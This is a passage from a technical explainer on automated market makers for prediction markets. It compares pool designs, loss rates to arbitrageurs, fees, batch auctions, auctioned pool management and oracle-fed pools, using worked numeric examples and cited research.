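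Li and Vaughan proved that every pool that deepens with trading has such a range. Its width measures how much information the pool's prices leave out, and widening it raises the possible profit. They designed a family of pools that start out like an ordinary LMSR and deepen later, which avoids the wild early prices. They also write that any of these pools can make money only if there is enough trading, its prices add up to more than $1, and traders disagree with each other.

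The last condition fails when the result becomes known. Suppose trading in the example stops with YES at 95 cents. The pool makes about $1 if the event happens and $351 if it doesn't. If trading stays open and people who know the result buy YES up to 99.8 cents, they take the pool's earlier profit of $69.31 and leave it with a loss of $6.47, nearly the maximum. So the design keeps the worst case small, but the pool's profit depends on the market closing while the result is still in doubt.

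### Prices that have to end at 0 or 1

A cap on the total loss does not determine when the losses occur. An LMSR pool might lose a few dollars over several months and then most of its value on the last evening. To plan for that, a sponsor needs to know how the price is likely to move.

Because the price has no predictable drift and must finish at 0 or 1, the current price determines how much movement remains on average. If YES is at price p, the squares of the remaining price moves add up to p(1 − p) on average, which is 0.25 at 50 cents and 0.09 at 90 cents. Spread evenly, a total of 0.25 makes a typical daily move of 5 cents over 100 days, or 16 cents over 10 days. If a contract stays near 50 cents without moving much, the remaining total stays near 0.25 and has to occur in less time.

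Moallemi and Robinson (2024), in *pm-AMM*, worked this out for contests decided by a running score. Their simplest example is a bet on whether 1,001 coin flips will produce more heads than tails. One flip barely changes the odds early on, but it changes them a lot if the count is level with three flips to go. They suggest that the score difference in a basketball game, the vote margin in an election, and the gap between Bitcoin's price and a target behave roughly this way.

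In the model, the score moves as a random walk, and YES pays if the score is above zero at the end. The price is then

p = Φ(lead / typical size of the remaining score movement)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z. A team whose lead equals one typical remaining movement has a price of 84 cents. The price itself moves at a rate of φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) divided by the square root of the time left, where φ is the height of the bell curve and Φ⁻¹ undoes Φ.

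With 100 days left, a contract at 50 cents typically moves 4 cents a day, and one at 5 cents moves 1 cent. With 25 days left, the moves are twice as large. With 4 days left, the contract at 50 cents moves about 20 cents a day. These figures are the same for high-scoring and low-scoring sports, because larger swings in the score also make any given lead less safe, and the two effects cancel.

### A curve that loses at the same rate at every price

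The last section gave the pool's loss rate as half the bend of its value curve, −V″(p), times the variance rate of the price. Moallemi and Robinson looked for a curve that makes this loss the same fraction of the pool's value at every price, and they call a pool with such a curve uniform. In 2026, Moallemi and colleagues extended the idea to many other kinds of price movement. They split the price's movement into G(p), which depends on the price, and a factor that depends only on the time. The loss is the same fraction of V at every price if

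G(p)² × V″(p) + β × V(p) = 0

with V equal to zero at prices of 0 and 1. The constant β sets how fast the pool loses. Where G is large, so that the price moves a lot, the curve has to bend less for each dollar in the pool.

For example, if G(p) is the square root of p(1 − p), then V = p(1 − p) is a solution. Its second derivative is −2, so the first term is −2p(1 − p), and the sum is zero when β = 2. Moallemi and colleagues proved that a suitable curve exists for a wide range of price movements, and that nearly any sensible curve is uniform for some kind of movement.

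| How the price moves | G(p) | Uniform pool, V(p) | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score contest | φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) | φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) | 1 |
| Many small independent clues, each shifting the odds by a similar percentage | p(1 − p) | 2√(p(1 − p)), the constant product pool | 1/4 |
| Random sampling, as in the spread of a gene through a population | √(p(1 − p)) | p(1 − p) | 2 |
| Equal-sized moves at every price until it reaches 0 or 1 | 1 | sin(πp) | 9.87 |
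| The movement that suits the LMSR | √(p(1 − p)H(p)) | H(p), the LMSR pool | 1 |

The constant product pool and the LMSR therefore each suit a particular kind of event, but neither suits the score contest. The next table gives the share of its value that each pool loses per unit of time in such a contest, as a multiple of 1/(time left). With ten days left, 0.50 means a loss of 5% a day.

| Price of YES | Constant product | LMSR | Uniform pool |
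|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 20 cents | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 5 cents | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 1 cent | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

The constant product pool's loss rate rises without limit as the price approaches 0 or 1. Moallemi and colleagues proved that any curve other than the uniform one has a loss rate above 0.50 at some price, so the uniform pool has the lowest maximum loss rate.

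For the score contest, the uniform pool's holdings satisfy

(y − x) × Φ((y − x)/L) + L × φ((y − x)/L) − y = 0

where x is the number of YES shares, y the number of NO shares and L the scale of the pool. The price is Φ((y − x)/L).

If a uniform pool and a constant product pool are each worth $100 at a price of 50 cents, moving the price to 51 cents takes 6.3 shares in the uniform pool and 4.0 in the constant product pool. But moving the price from 1 cent to 2 takes a bet of about $1 in the uniform pool, compared with $4.24 in the constant product pool. The uniform pool puts more of its money at prices where the result is in doubt and less where it looks settled, so bets can distort its price more easily on long shots.

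Either pool still loses its whole $100 if it stays open until the answer is known. Moallemi and Robinson state that without fees, the only curve that loses nothing is one that never trades, and that a smaller loss means a shallower pool. The rates in the table are per dollar of the pool's current value. With ten days left, the $100 constant product pool loses about $3.18 a day at 50 cents but $1.80 a day at 1 cent, because at that price it is worth only $19.90.

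The per-dollar rate matters most when several people share a pool and can leave. In a constant product pool, an alert depositor would withdraw when the price neared an extreme and come back when it returned to the middle. Less attentive depositors would then carry more of the loss, and the pool would be shallowest when it was losing fastest. In a uniform pool, nobody gains by timing the price. A single sponsor benefits less, but gets a budget that doesn't depend on the path the price takes, which Moallemi and colleagues compare to an interest rate on the money in the pool. They acknowledge that a sponsor who cares most about accuracy near 50 cents, perhaps because a decision depends on it, might prefer an uneven curve.

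### Withdrawing money as the end approaches

In the score contest, the loss rate is the same at every price but rises over time, because it equals 0.50 divided by the time left. The pool's average value is proportional to the square root of the time left, so 71% remains halfway through and 50% remains after three quarters. The last quarter therefore loses as much as the first three combined.

Moallemi and Robinson's remedy is to withdraw money on a fixed schedule, shrinking the pool's scale in proportion to the square root of the time left. Suppose a sponsor puts $100 into a 100-day market. On the first day the pool loses 0.5% of $100, or 50 cents. By day 50 the pool is worth $50 on average and loses 1% a day, which is again 50 cents. The sponsor has by then lost $25 and withdrawn $25 on average. By day 100 the average loss and the average withdrawal have each reached $50.

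The schedule reduces the loss only by keeping less money in the pool while the price moves most. As a result, bets near the end move the price further than they would have in the original pool, and the sponsor gets a less reliable forecast in the final days than a full pool would have given.

The 2026 paper gives a formula for other schedules. A sponsor picks the share of the money to lose by each date, and the formula gives the scale of the pool. A sponsor can also keep some of the money as cash. To lose $25 of the $100 at a steady 25 cents a day, the sponsor puts $50 in the pool at the start. A front-loaded plan loses the same $25 but starts with all $100 in the pool and withdraws faster. It loses 50 cents on the first day, about $16.67 by day 50, and 12.5 cents on the last day. That plan might suit a sponsor who needs a good early forecast.

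A steady plan in this contest cannot lose more than half, because losing more would require more than $100 in the pool on the first day. The one-half limit is specific to the score model, though. If information arrives with the same timing, a steady plan that starts fully invested loses β/2 of the money. For the random-sampling movement in the table, β is 2, so the plan loses all of the money, and the sponsor withdraws nothing along the way. For the movement that suits the constant product pool, the loss is one eighth, because much more of it falls in the last moments, after the sponsor has withdrawn most of the money.

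The $50 that comes out is also an average, and part of it is in shares, not cash. At a price of 80 cents, a tenth of the uniform pool is about 2.8 YES shares and 23.9 NO shares. The sponsor can turn 2.8 pairs into $2.80, which leaves 21.1 NO shares, worth $4.22 if someone will pay 20 cents for each. In a thin market, there may be no buyer at that price. Keeping the shares costs nothing on average, but it makes part of the withdrawal a bet on NO.

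### What the proofs leave out

The models include no fees and assume that the price moves smoothly, that everyone knows the end date, and that the designer knows G. Moallemi and Robinson say the model fits basketball better than soccer, where goals are rare and each one makes the price jump. They expect it to fail altogether for a question such as whether an earthquake will happen before some date.

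Price jumps can reverse the ranking of the pools. If a court ruling takes the price from 50 to 90 cents at once, the $100 uniform pool loses $56, the constant product pool $40, and an LMSR pool of the same value $53. The uniform pool has more depth around 50 cents, so it sells more shares before its price reaches 90 cents. It would have lost less per dollar than the constant product pool if the price had moved in small steps near 5 cents.

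An early answer is worse for the withdrawal schedule. In the 100-day example, the sponsor has on average lost $5 and withdrawn $5 by day 10, and $90 is still in the pool. If one candidate drops out that day and settles the question, the sponsor loses the $90 too, for a total loss of about $95 instead of the planned $50. Early answers are common because many prediction market questions have a deadline but no fixed date.

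A designer can choose the curve without knowing how volatile the price will be overall. If all the moves turn out twice as large as expected, the same curve is still uniform, but the pool loses faster than planned. The designer does need to know how the size of the moves changes with the price, since that determines the curve. Moallemi and colleagues leave fitting G and the timing to real market data for future work, so which row of their catalogue suits an election or a weather market remains a guess.

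The proofs also assume that arbitrageurs correct the pool's price continuously, but a $100 pool might wait days for a correction. The delay slightly helps a sponsor who withdraws on a schedule, because shares withdrawn before a correction avoid the resulting loss.

Fees could change the best schedule for withdrawing money as well as the profit. Moallemi and Robinson point out that ordinary trading may pick up as the market nears its end. A provider who has withdrawn most of the money by then would miss the days that bring in the most fees.

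### Pairing YES with cash

All these pools hold YES shares against NO shares and end up worth nothing. A pool could instead pair YES shares with dollars, as crypto pools pair ether with dollars, to try to keep some value at the end. The value curve is enough to test this idea.

A constant product pool of YES and cash is worth 2L√p, where p is the price of YES and L² is the product of the two holdings. To be worth $100 at a price of 50 cents, it holds 100 YES shares and $50. If the event happens, arbitrageurs buy YES from the pool as the price rises, and the pool ends with 70.7 shares and $70.71, worth $141.42 in total. Without any trading, the original holdings would have been worth $150. If the event fails, the pool buys YES as the price falls until it has spent all its cash, and it ends with only worthless shares. The original holdings would have been worth $50.

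The cash pool's average loss compared with holding is $29.29, against $100 for the YES-and-NO pool, but the cash pool is also much shallower. One share moves its price from 50 to 51 cents, compared with four in the YES-and-NO pool. Matching that depth would take $400 and raise the average loss to about $117, so at 50 cents the cash pool loses about 17% more for the same depth. Half the money in the cash pool is also a bet that the event will happen.

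The loss has also shifted toward low prices. In the score contest, the cash pool loses 0.08 of its value per unit of time at 50 cents, in the units of the earlier table, and almost nothing near $1. It loses 0.53 at 5 cents and 0.89 at 1 cent, which is nearly as bad as the ordinary constant product pool. A provider who is confident that the event will happen might like that trade, but one with no opinion has taken on an even chance of losing all $400.

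### Pools that anyone can join

A pool funded by depositors instead of a single sponsor needs a fair way for people to join after trading has started. Amini and colleagues let a newcomer add shares only in proportion to what the pool already holds. Take the pool from the first section after the $10 bet, with 90.9 YES and 110 NO. A newcomer with $11 turns it into 11 YES and 11 NO, puts in 9.1 YES and 11 NO, and keeps 1.9 YES. The pool is 10% deeper and its price is still just under 55 cents. Putting in all 22 shares would have pulled the price towards 50 cents. If nobody trades afterwards, the newcomer gets the same deposit back. *A General Theory of Liquidity Provisioning for Prediction Markets* (2023) also lets each depositor choose the price range in which their money is available.

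The pool designed by Amini and colleagues charges fees only on the part of a bet that carries risk. A trader who buys 10 YES and 10 NO is certain to receive $10, so they pay no fee. Without this rule, buying YES directly would cost a different amount from reaching the same position by selling NO. The pool pays the fees to depositors immediately instead of adding them to its holdings, so the fees don't affect the price.

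The design was tested on the betting odds for the 2023 Super Bowl over the two weeks before the game. A constant product pool with a 1% fee followed the midpoint of one bookmaker's prices. Its depositors would have earned about 5.4% from Kansas City's win, but would have lost about 0.7% if Philadelphia had won. A 1.3% fee would have been enough for them to break even on a Philadelphia win. A second curve, with more of its depth around the middle, would have earned 15.7% if Kansas City won and lost 2.5% if Philadelphia did.

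Those returns depend heavily on the closing time. Betting stopped before kick-off, when the price was still near 50 cents, so the pool was closed during the match, when the outcome became known. Had it stayed open until the final whistle, it would have lost its entire deposit before fees. The backtest also counts every move in the bookmaker's odds as a trade that pays the fee, including moves too small to be worth trading on.

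In a second test, arbitrageurs traded only when the gap exceeded the fee. The best fee was around 1%, and the expected return was 1% to 6% over the two weeks. The simulated price in this test reversed whenever it reached the edge of the bookmaker's spread. These predictable reversals help a pool, which buys as the price falls and sells as it rises, but a real price is not guaranteed to reverse this way.

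Amini and colleagues recommend a time-varying fee for pools that might still be open when the result becomes certain. The fee would offset what better-informed bettors gain, but they leave its design to later work.

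## Fees, delays and auctions tested in models

A fee lets a pool recover part of what it loses to arbitrageurs. Suppose again that an LMSR pool with b = 100 has YES at 50 cents and the outside price moves to 60. Without a fee, the pool loses $2.01 on average. With a fee of 2 cents a share, the arbitrageur stops when the pool's price reaches 58 cents, because another share would cost 60 cents with the fee, which is its expected value. The pool sells 32.28 shares instead of 40.55 and collects 65 cents in fees, which reduces its average loss to $1.29. With a 4-cent fee, its price stops at 56 cents and it loses $0.72 on average. With a 10-cent fee, nobody trades, so the pool loses nothing and its price stays at 50 cents.

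The fee reduces liquidity providers' losses partly by leaving the price wrong. That matters little for a pool that trades ether, because anyone can look up ether's price on a large exchange. It matters more for a prediction market, whose sponsor is usually paying to get an accurate price. Most methods for taking value back from arbitrageurs come from research on crypto exchanges, where this problem is less important.

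### How fees change the loss over time

A fee saves more when the price moves back and forth. If the outside price returns from 60 to 50 cents, the pool without a fee loses another $2.04. The price in the pool with a 2-cent fee moves only from 58 to 52 cents, so that pool loses 73 cents. Over the round trip, it loses $2.02, compared with $4.05 for the pool without a fee.

Milionis, Moallemi and Roughgarden (2023), in *Automated Market Making and Arbitrage Profits in the Presence of Fees*, worked out the saving for a pool on a blockchain, where arbitrageurs can trade only when a new block of transactions goes through. Their profit is roughly the LVR multiplied by the share of blocks in which the gap is wide enough to be worth trading on after the fee. That share is

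1 / (1 + fee / typical price move over half the time between blocks)

If ether typically moves 5% a day and blocks are 12 seconds apart, the typical move over 6 seconds is about 0.04%. A fee of 0.3% is about seven times as large, so the share is 12%. The pool's loss to arbitrageurs falls from about 0.03% of its value a day to 0.004%.

The formula shows why the fee works less well in a thin market. Suppose a contract near 50 cents typically moves 3 cents a day. Without a fee, the pool with b = 100 loses an average of about 18 cents a day, however often arbitrageurs check the price. With a 2-cent fee, it loses about 3 cents a day if they check every hour on average, 9 cents if they check once a day, and 13 cents if they check once a week. Arbitrageurs who watch constantly trade as soon as the gap between the pool's price and the outside price passes 2 cents, so they earn very little on each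 trade. Those who check once a week may find a gap of 8 cents, and the fee recovers only part of it.

Competition among arbitrageurs also affects how much the pool loses. In the earlier example, the outside price moves up or down by 5 cents on Monday and again on Tuesday. With a 2-cent fee, competing arbitrageurs correct the pool on both days and make 44 cents on average. A lone arbitrageur who ignores Monday's gap and trades only on Tuesday night makes 64 cents. Milionis and colleagues assume that arbitrageurs take any profit at once because a rival would otherwise get it, but they note that a lone arbitrageur might do better by waiting. If one waits, the pool loses more and its price is wrong for longer.

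A fixed fee also protects the pool less as the price becomes more volatile. If arbitrageurs watch closely, their profit grows with the cube of volatility, compared with the square when there is no fee. In the score contest from the last section, a contract at 50 cents typically moves 4 cents a day with 100 days left and 20 cents a day with 4 days left. The pool's loss under a fixed fee could therefore be up to 125 times as large with 4 days left as with 100.

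Pools can respond to these losses by raising fees when volatility rises. *Optimal Fees for Liquidity Provision in Automated Market Makers* (2025) simulates crypto pools whose customers can trade on an exchange instead. In normal conditions, the most profitable fee was close to the cost of trading on the exchange and hardly changed. In very volatile periods, a high fee protected depositors from severe losses. The results support a simple schedule that switches to a higher fee when volatility passes a threshold. A prediction market can sometimes plan the switch in advance because the timing of some events, such as polls closing, is known.

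With a 2-cent fee and arbitrageurs who watch closely, the pool's price can be anywhere within 2 cents of the outside price and is off by about 1 cent on average. A flat fee distorts prices proportionally more near the extremes, where the pool can stay at 1 cent while the outside price is 3 cents, which implies three times the probability. The fee also reduces the reward for gathering information. The trader in the earlier example, who could read a court filing and learn whether the chance was 60% or 40%, would make $1.29 instead of $2.01. This is a drawback for a sponsor, although a depositor who wants a profit might not care.

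Of these protections, only fees have much of a track record on event contracts. Amini and colleagues tested them on the Super Bowl odds, and Polymarket introduced them on its fast crypto markets in 2026.

### Repricing faster or refusing informed traders

A maker who updates prices often loses less to stale ones, and a maker who can recognise informed traders can refuse to trade with them. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* measures how much of one makes up for a lack of the other. In its model, a maker posts a buying price and a selling price and cannot change them until the next update. Just before the update, informed traders see the new outside price and trade if it has moved past the maker's price. The maker needs a spread wide enough for income from everyone else to cover these losses.

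The researchers calibrated the model on ether prices from Binance, a large crypto exchange, between June and August 2026. The price moved by an average of 0.0029% over one second and 0.0188% over twelve seconds, the time between Ethereum blocks. Because the one-second move is 84.5% smaller, a maker who reprices every twelve seconds has to refuse at least 84.5% of informed orders to offer the same spread as one who reprices every second and refuses none. If price moves followed a bell curve, the figure would be 71.1%. The calibrated figure is higher because ether's price did not move in 73% of the seconds and made most of its moves in bursts.

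The researchers also looked at 1.7 million trades in four pools that swap ether for a dollar-pegged token. When ether had moved by more than 0.1% in the past minute, traders who followed the trend got prices 0.11 percentage points better than those who traded against it. On average, the trend followers got slightly better prices than on Binance. This confirms that slow pools sell at stale prices, but the 84.5% figure comes from the Binance data and the model rather than these trades. The model also assumes that screening is free and never turns away an uninformed trader, so a real maker would find screening harder.

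The study did not test event contracts, but the formula suggests how they would behave. If a price moves only on rare news, the chance of a move in twelve seconds is about twelve times the chance in one second, so the required screening rate is 11 in 12, or about 92%. A hobbyist who checks an offer once an hour would have to refuse 59 out of 60 informed orders to match a firm that reprices every minute. The hobbyist cannot refuse any of them in an order book, where an offer is open to anyone. A pool with no gatekeeper cannot refuse orders either, and its price changes only when someone trades.

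Of the two defences, faster repricing makes the price more accurate, while refusing informed traders makes it less accurate by keeping their information out, at least until the maker learns it elsewhere. A sponsor who subsidised a pool to learn what such traders know would be turning away the people the subsidy was meant to attract.

### Trading in batches

Another approach is a batch auction, in which the market collects orders for a set time and carries them out together. An arbitrageur who reacts in a tenth of a second then has no advantage over someone who reacts in five seconds, as long as both orders arrive before the batch closes.

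*The Case For Alternative Ordering Mechanisms in Prediction Markets* proposes that order-book exchanges process orders in batches, with cancellations first, then new offers, and then the orders that accept offers. A maker who sees the news before the batch closes could always withdraw a stale offer. The proposed batches last 10 seconds for live sports, a minute for news and an hour for elections at least three years away. According to the article, makers would likely respond with tighter spreads and larger offers, but the big platforms are unlikely to adopt the idea because they benefit from high trading volume. The article includes no test of the proposal.

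According to the model in *Discrete or continuous trading?*, batch trading can, on balance, make a market less liquid unless batches are very frequent or very rare. Fast traders post more offers in a batch market, and those offers still go stale if the batch closes before their owners have processed the news. This increases arbitrage profits and widens spreads, although competition between arbitrageurs narrows spreads. The model is based on the stock market and its fast traders. In a market with five casual participants, few would react within the same ten seconds, and a daily batch might help mainly by giving them a common time to trade.

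Batches can protect a pool more completely. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* describes a design by Canidio and Fritsch (2023) in which everyone in a batch trades at the pool's price after the batch. If the constant product pool holds 100 YES and 100 NO and the outside price moves from 50 to 60 cents, arbitrageurs pay an ordinary pool $22.47 for 40.82 YES shares. They pay the batch pool $25.00 for 41.67 shares, or 60 cents each. The batch pool's price reaches 60 cents and the pool loses nothing, because it sold every share at the new price.

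The arbitrageurs make nothing either, and they trade this much only because they compete. At any lower batch price, one of them could profit by ordering more. A lone arbitrageur trading in a single batch would stop when the pool's price reached about 55 cents and make $1.01. If no one else traded, the arbitrageur could instead buy a few shares in every batch. The pool's price would then rise gradually, as in an ordinary pool, and the profit would approach the full $2.02.

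Batching also makes prices less current. With hourly batches, the price can be an hour old, which hardly matters for an election three years away but would make the market of little use on election night. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* cites a finding by Fricke and Gerig that the best interval between batches for a typical large American stock is a few seconds. These studies give no similar estimate for event contracts.

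### Selling the right to correct the price

Some designs redirect to the pool part of what arbitrageurs on a blockchain already pay to trade first.

*An Automated Market Maker Minimizing Loss-Versus-Rebalancing* (McMenamin, Daza and Mazorra, 2022) describes a pool called Diamond that keeps a fixed share of each arbitrage profit. With the share at 75%, the 50-to-60-cent example works as follows.

1. In an ordinary pool, the arbitrageur would put in 22.47 NO shares and take out 18.35 YES shares. Diamond allows a quarter of that trade, 5.62 NO for 4.59 YES. The arbitrageur makes 51 cents instead of $2.02 and may have to pay most of it to whoever assembles the block for the right to trade.
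2. This trade moves the pool's price only to about 52.5 cents. To bring it to 60 cents, the pool sets aside 25 of its YES shares in a separate vault.
3. Later, the pool exchanges half of the vault, 12.5 YES shares, for 18.75 NO shares at the outside price and takes everything back. It ends up worth $99.49, compared with $97.98 for the ordinary pool.

Between the second and third steps, the pool is about 14% shallower than at the start. The third step also requires a buyer for the 12.5 YES shares at 60 cents. McMenamin and colleagues suggest an auction or a contract with the arbitrageur, and prove that this costs nothing on average if traders can buy and sell freely at the outside price. That assumption is safer for ether than for a prediction market contract with hardly any buyers.

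Other people can trade with a Diamond pool only after an arbitrageur has accepted the terms for that block, so the designers suggest lowering the pool's share of the arbitrage profit while nobody is trading, to zero if necessary, and restoring it afterwards. A quiet prediction market could spend weeks with the share at zero, and the first arbitrageur to trade when news arrived would keep the whole profit.

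Prices are less accurate under Diamond because traders earn less for correcting them. A trader who keeps only a quarter of the profit needs a gap twice as wide before a correction that costs $1 pays off. With b at 100, the required gap rises from about 7 cents to about 14. With b at 10,000, it rises from 0.7 cents to 1.4, which few readers of the price would notice. Diamond is therefore better suited to deep pools. Its designers tested it only in simulations of crypto pools.

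### Renting out the whole pool

Adams, Moallemi and colleagues (2024), in *am-AMM*, propose an advance auction for the right to manage a pool. Anyone can bid a rent per block, backed by a deposit. The highest bidder becomes the manager after a short delay, and the pool passes the rent on to its depositors. The manager sets the trading fee, up to a maximum, and keeps all the fee income.

Because the manager receives the fees, the manager can effectively trade without paying them. If the fee is 2 cents and the outside price is 1 cent away, only the manager can profit from the gap. The manager's trades therefore correct price gaps smaller than the fee, which would normally remain. If several people bid to be manager, competition should push the rent up to nearly what the manager expects to earn. Depositors can withdraw if the rent is too low, but they pay the manager a tiny charge, which stops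 them from withdrawing just before an arbitrage trade.

In the earlier ether example, arbitrageurs still take 12% of the LVR from a pool with a 0.3% fee. In the managed pool, outsiders take less than 0.1% because the price rarely moves by more than the fee between two blocks. Adams and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that a managed pool would attract more deposits than an ordinary pool with any fixed fee. One assumption is that arbitrage losses are the same fraction of the pool's value at every price. This is true of a constant product pool of ether and dollars, but usually not of a pool of YES and NO shares. Moallemi and colleagues designed their uniform pools for prediction markets to have this property, at least before fees.

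None of these papers combines the two, but their numbers give an idea of the rent. With ten days left in a score contest, a $100 uniform pool loses about $5 a day, so well-informed bidders should offer close to that in rent. The rent would rise as the end approached. For an ordinary LMSR pool with b = 100, the lifetime loss spread over 100 days is only 69 cents a day, and few people would watch a market and lock up a deposit for that. At b = 10,000, the loss is $69 a day.

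McMenamin and colleagues criticised an earlier design of this type because it sells the arbitrage profit at a predicted value, while Diamond takes a share of the actual profit. A bidder who privately expects a large move can pay the usual rent and take much more out of the pool. In prediction markets this could happen often, for example if a court clerk bid for the pool the day before a ruling. The delay before a new manager takes over protects only against news that breaks before the delay ends. Adams and colleagues also warn that when trades are visible in advance, the manager can exploit them by moving the price against the traders first.

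### Holding part of the pool back

Ko and Jeong (2026), in *Partially Active Automated Market Makers*, propose a simpler design that needs no auction. At the start of each block, the pool makes only a fixed share of its holdings available for trading. The rest stays inactive until the next block, when the pool divides all its holdings again.

Suppose half of the pool's money is active in each block, and the outside price moves from 50 to 60 cents and stays there. In the first block, arbitrageurs move the active half to 60 cents, which brings the pool's overall price to 55 cents. The overall price is 57.5 cents after the second block and 58.8 after the third. Arbitrageurs earn about $1.35 in total, instead of the $2.02 they would earn if all the money were active, because they trade against only half of it each time and the price gap keeps shrinking. In Ko and Jeong's general result, making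 half of the money active reduces the loss from a small move by a third.

A trader who wants to buy over several blocks can still use the whole pool, so the design gives more depth than depositing half as much money. Ko and Jeong also solve for the share that best balances lower losses against slower correction. They simulate pools with ordinary traders and fees. All of this concerns crypto assets.

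The design relies on arbitrageurs coming back. On Ethereum, they can return 12 seconds later at little cost. In a thin prediction market, the first visit earns $1.01 and the second about 25 cents. If each visit costs $1, nobody makes the second one, and the price stays at 55 cents until more news arrives or somebody places a bet. The pool avoids half of its usual loss, but its price is still off by half of the original error.

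### Sudden jumps and too few arbitrageurs

Most of these models assume that prices move in small steps and that many arbitrageurs compete. But in a prediction market, a contract's price can jump from 50 to 99 cents while only one person is watching.

The table shows the average loss from that jump for a constant product pool worth $100 at a price of 50 cents. The third column is for the case of one arbitrageur who can take as long as necessary before trading closes.

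| Design | Loss with many arbitrageurs | Loss with one patient arbitrageur | Pool's price after the first block with many arbitrageurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pool | $80 | $80 | 99 cents |
| Fee of 2 cents a share | $66 | $66 | 97 cents |
| Batch trading at one price | $0 | Up to $80 | 99 cents |
| Diamond, keeping 75% | $20 | Up to $80 | 99 cents |
| Managed pool, 2-cent fee | About $66 after rent | About $80 | 99 cents |
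| Half of the pool active | $57 | Up to $80 | 91 cents |

The fee saves $14 out of $80, or 18%. The same fee saved 36% in the 50-to-60-cent example. The percentage is lower here because the fee takes a fixed amount from each share, while the jump makes each share worth far more than the pool's price.

The managed pool does no better than the fee because the jump is far larger than 2 cents. Outsiders can buy from the pool until its price reaches 97 cents and make $66. The manager gets the fees on those trades and the last 2 cents of the correction, $14 in all, so no sensible bidder would have paid more than that for the chance of the jump. Managers profit from many small moves, so a contract whose price stays still for months and then jumps offers them almost no profit to bid for.

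With only one arbitrageur, most of the other savings can disappear. The batch pool and the partially active pool rely on other traders taking whatever the first one leaves. If nobody does, a patient trader can buy a little at a time at prices close to those of an ordinary pool. In the Diamond pool, a lone arbitrageur can wait until the designers' rule has cut the pool's share to zero. In the managed pool, a lone arbitrageur would be the only bidder and would pay almost no rent. In each case the delay also leaves the pool's price out of date, so the sponsor loses the money and gets the information late.

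Jia and Yu (2026), in *Optimal Trading Speed on Blockchain*, found some evidence that shorter block times weaken competition between arbitrageurs. In July 2025, Base, a blockchain operated by the crypto exchange Coinbase, cut the time between blocks from 2 seconds to 0.2 seconds. With shorter blocks, two arbitrageurs trading on the same price gap are less likely to land in the same block and have to bid against each other. Jia and Yu compared a large pool on Base with trading on Arbitrum, a blockchain whose block time did not change. Bids for priority on the largest tenth of arbitrage trades fell by 73%. Arbitrageurs took about 29% less from the pool than before but kept 40% more, because they paid so much less to trade first.

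Faster blocks brought the pool's price closer to the outside price, as Milionis and colleagues' formula would suggest, but the pool's depth fell by about 19%. Jia and Yu attribute the fall to one active provider who could now withdraw before many of the arbitrage trades and leave the losses to the other providers, which made depositing less attractive to passive providers. The study covers one pool on one blockchain over four months. Still, if arbitrageurs don't end up competing for the same trade in a busy ether pool with 0.2-second blocks, they will hardly ever compete over a gap worth $2 in an obscure election market. A longer auction, perhaps an hour long, would give a second bidder time to arrive, but the price would stay wrong for that hour.

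The trade-off is easier at the very end of a market, because a sponsor loses little by charging a very high fee or closing the pool once the result is public. The operator can schedule this in advance for a football match, which ends at a predictable time. For an unscheduled event such as a resignation, the pool's software would have to react to the price jump itself, which appears in an ordinary pool only after the first arbitrageur has bought.

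## Pools that copy an outside price

An ordinary pool calculates its price only from its own holdings, so the price doesn't catch up with an outside price until an arbitrageur trades with the pool. If the pool's software also read the price on a larger venue, it could update the pool's price as soon as the outside price moved, and the sponsor would not have to lose money to arbitrageurs to get the price corrected.

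The best argument for reading an outside price directly, instead of running a pool that copies it, starts from Hanson's reason for running a pool at a loss, which is that the subsidy buys information. An arbitrageur who sees 60 cents on a busy exchange and buys from the pool at 50 needs to know only what the exchange displays, yet a pool with b = 100 still pays them $2.01. If all the pool's news arrives this way, then by the time the question resolves the sponsor has spent $69.31 on a price that anyone could have looked up for free. The copy is also imprecise, because nobody bothers to correct small gaps. Fees and auctions reduce the loss, but the sponsor is still paying for a copy of the outside price. Reading that price directly costs only the data feed, and the sponsor can spend the savings on traders who know something the exchange's traders don't.

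### From the feed to the quote

Amini and Feinstein (2026), in *Oracle-Parametrized Constant Function Market Makers*, worked out a general theory of such pools. ("Oracle" is the blockchain term for a service that posts outside data where software can read it.) They had blockchain versions of company shares in mind, but the arithmetic also works for YES and NO shares, with prices expressed as odds, p/(1 − p). In one of their simplest designs, a setting λ between 0 and 1 determines how closely the pool follows the feed:

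pool's odds = (feed's odds)^λ × (NO held / YES held)^(1 − λ)

With λ at 0, this is the constant product pool. As λ approaches 1, the price comes to depend on the feed alone. Amini and Feinstein proved that in a much wider class of pools, the quote also lies between the feed's price and the price implied by the pool's own holdings, as long as the quote never fully reflects a change in the feed.

Suppose the pool with 100 YES and 100 NO shares has λ set at 0.8. The outside price rises from 50 to 60 cents, and the feed reports the change at once. The pool's price rises to 58 cents before anybody trades. Arbitrageurs then buy 17 YES shares, which closes the last 2 cents, and make 40 cents. They would make $2.02 from the ordinary constant product pool.

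The pool's own trades still move its price, but less than before. A $10 bet on YES moves it from 50 to 51 cents, instead of almost 55, because the same money makes the pool 1/(1 − λ) times as deep near the outside price, or five times here. The one-cent rise makes NO slightly cheaper, which encourages someone to take the other side.

Im, Kondratskiy and colleagues (2023) designed an earlier pool of this type for sports in *Onchain Sports Betting using UBET Automated Market Maker*. To keep a little-traded pool from drifting from the rest of the market, they estimate the fair odds from other bookmakers as well as from the pool. The pool turns a bet into shares much as the constant product pool does, but at an exchange rate that starts from the fair odds and gets worse as the bet gets larger. Depositors put in dollars and can withdraw only those not tied up by open bets. Im and colleagues report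 gains for depositors in their experiments but leave open how best to estimate the fair price.

### A test on stock quotes

Amini and Feinstein tested their design on second-by-second quotes from 2023 for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. They simulated a pool that traded a blockchain version of the fund, and they reset the pool to the market price every morning. Arbitrageurs compared the pool's price with the real quotes each second and traded whenever they could profit after the fee. The simulation had no other traders. In the best case, the feed updated every second and ran one second late. The researchers tried every λ from 0 to 0.99 and fees from zero to 0.5%.

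With the best settings, the pool lost roughly $0.10 a year on a $1 million deposit, after fees. Its tracking error, the typical distance between its price and the market's, was about 0.075%. The value of λ was about 0.84, which makes the pool about six times as deep as an ordinary one.

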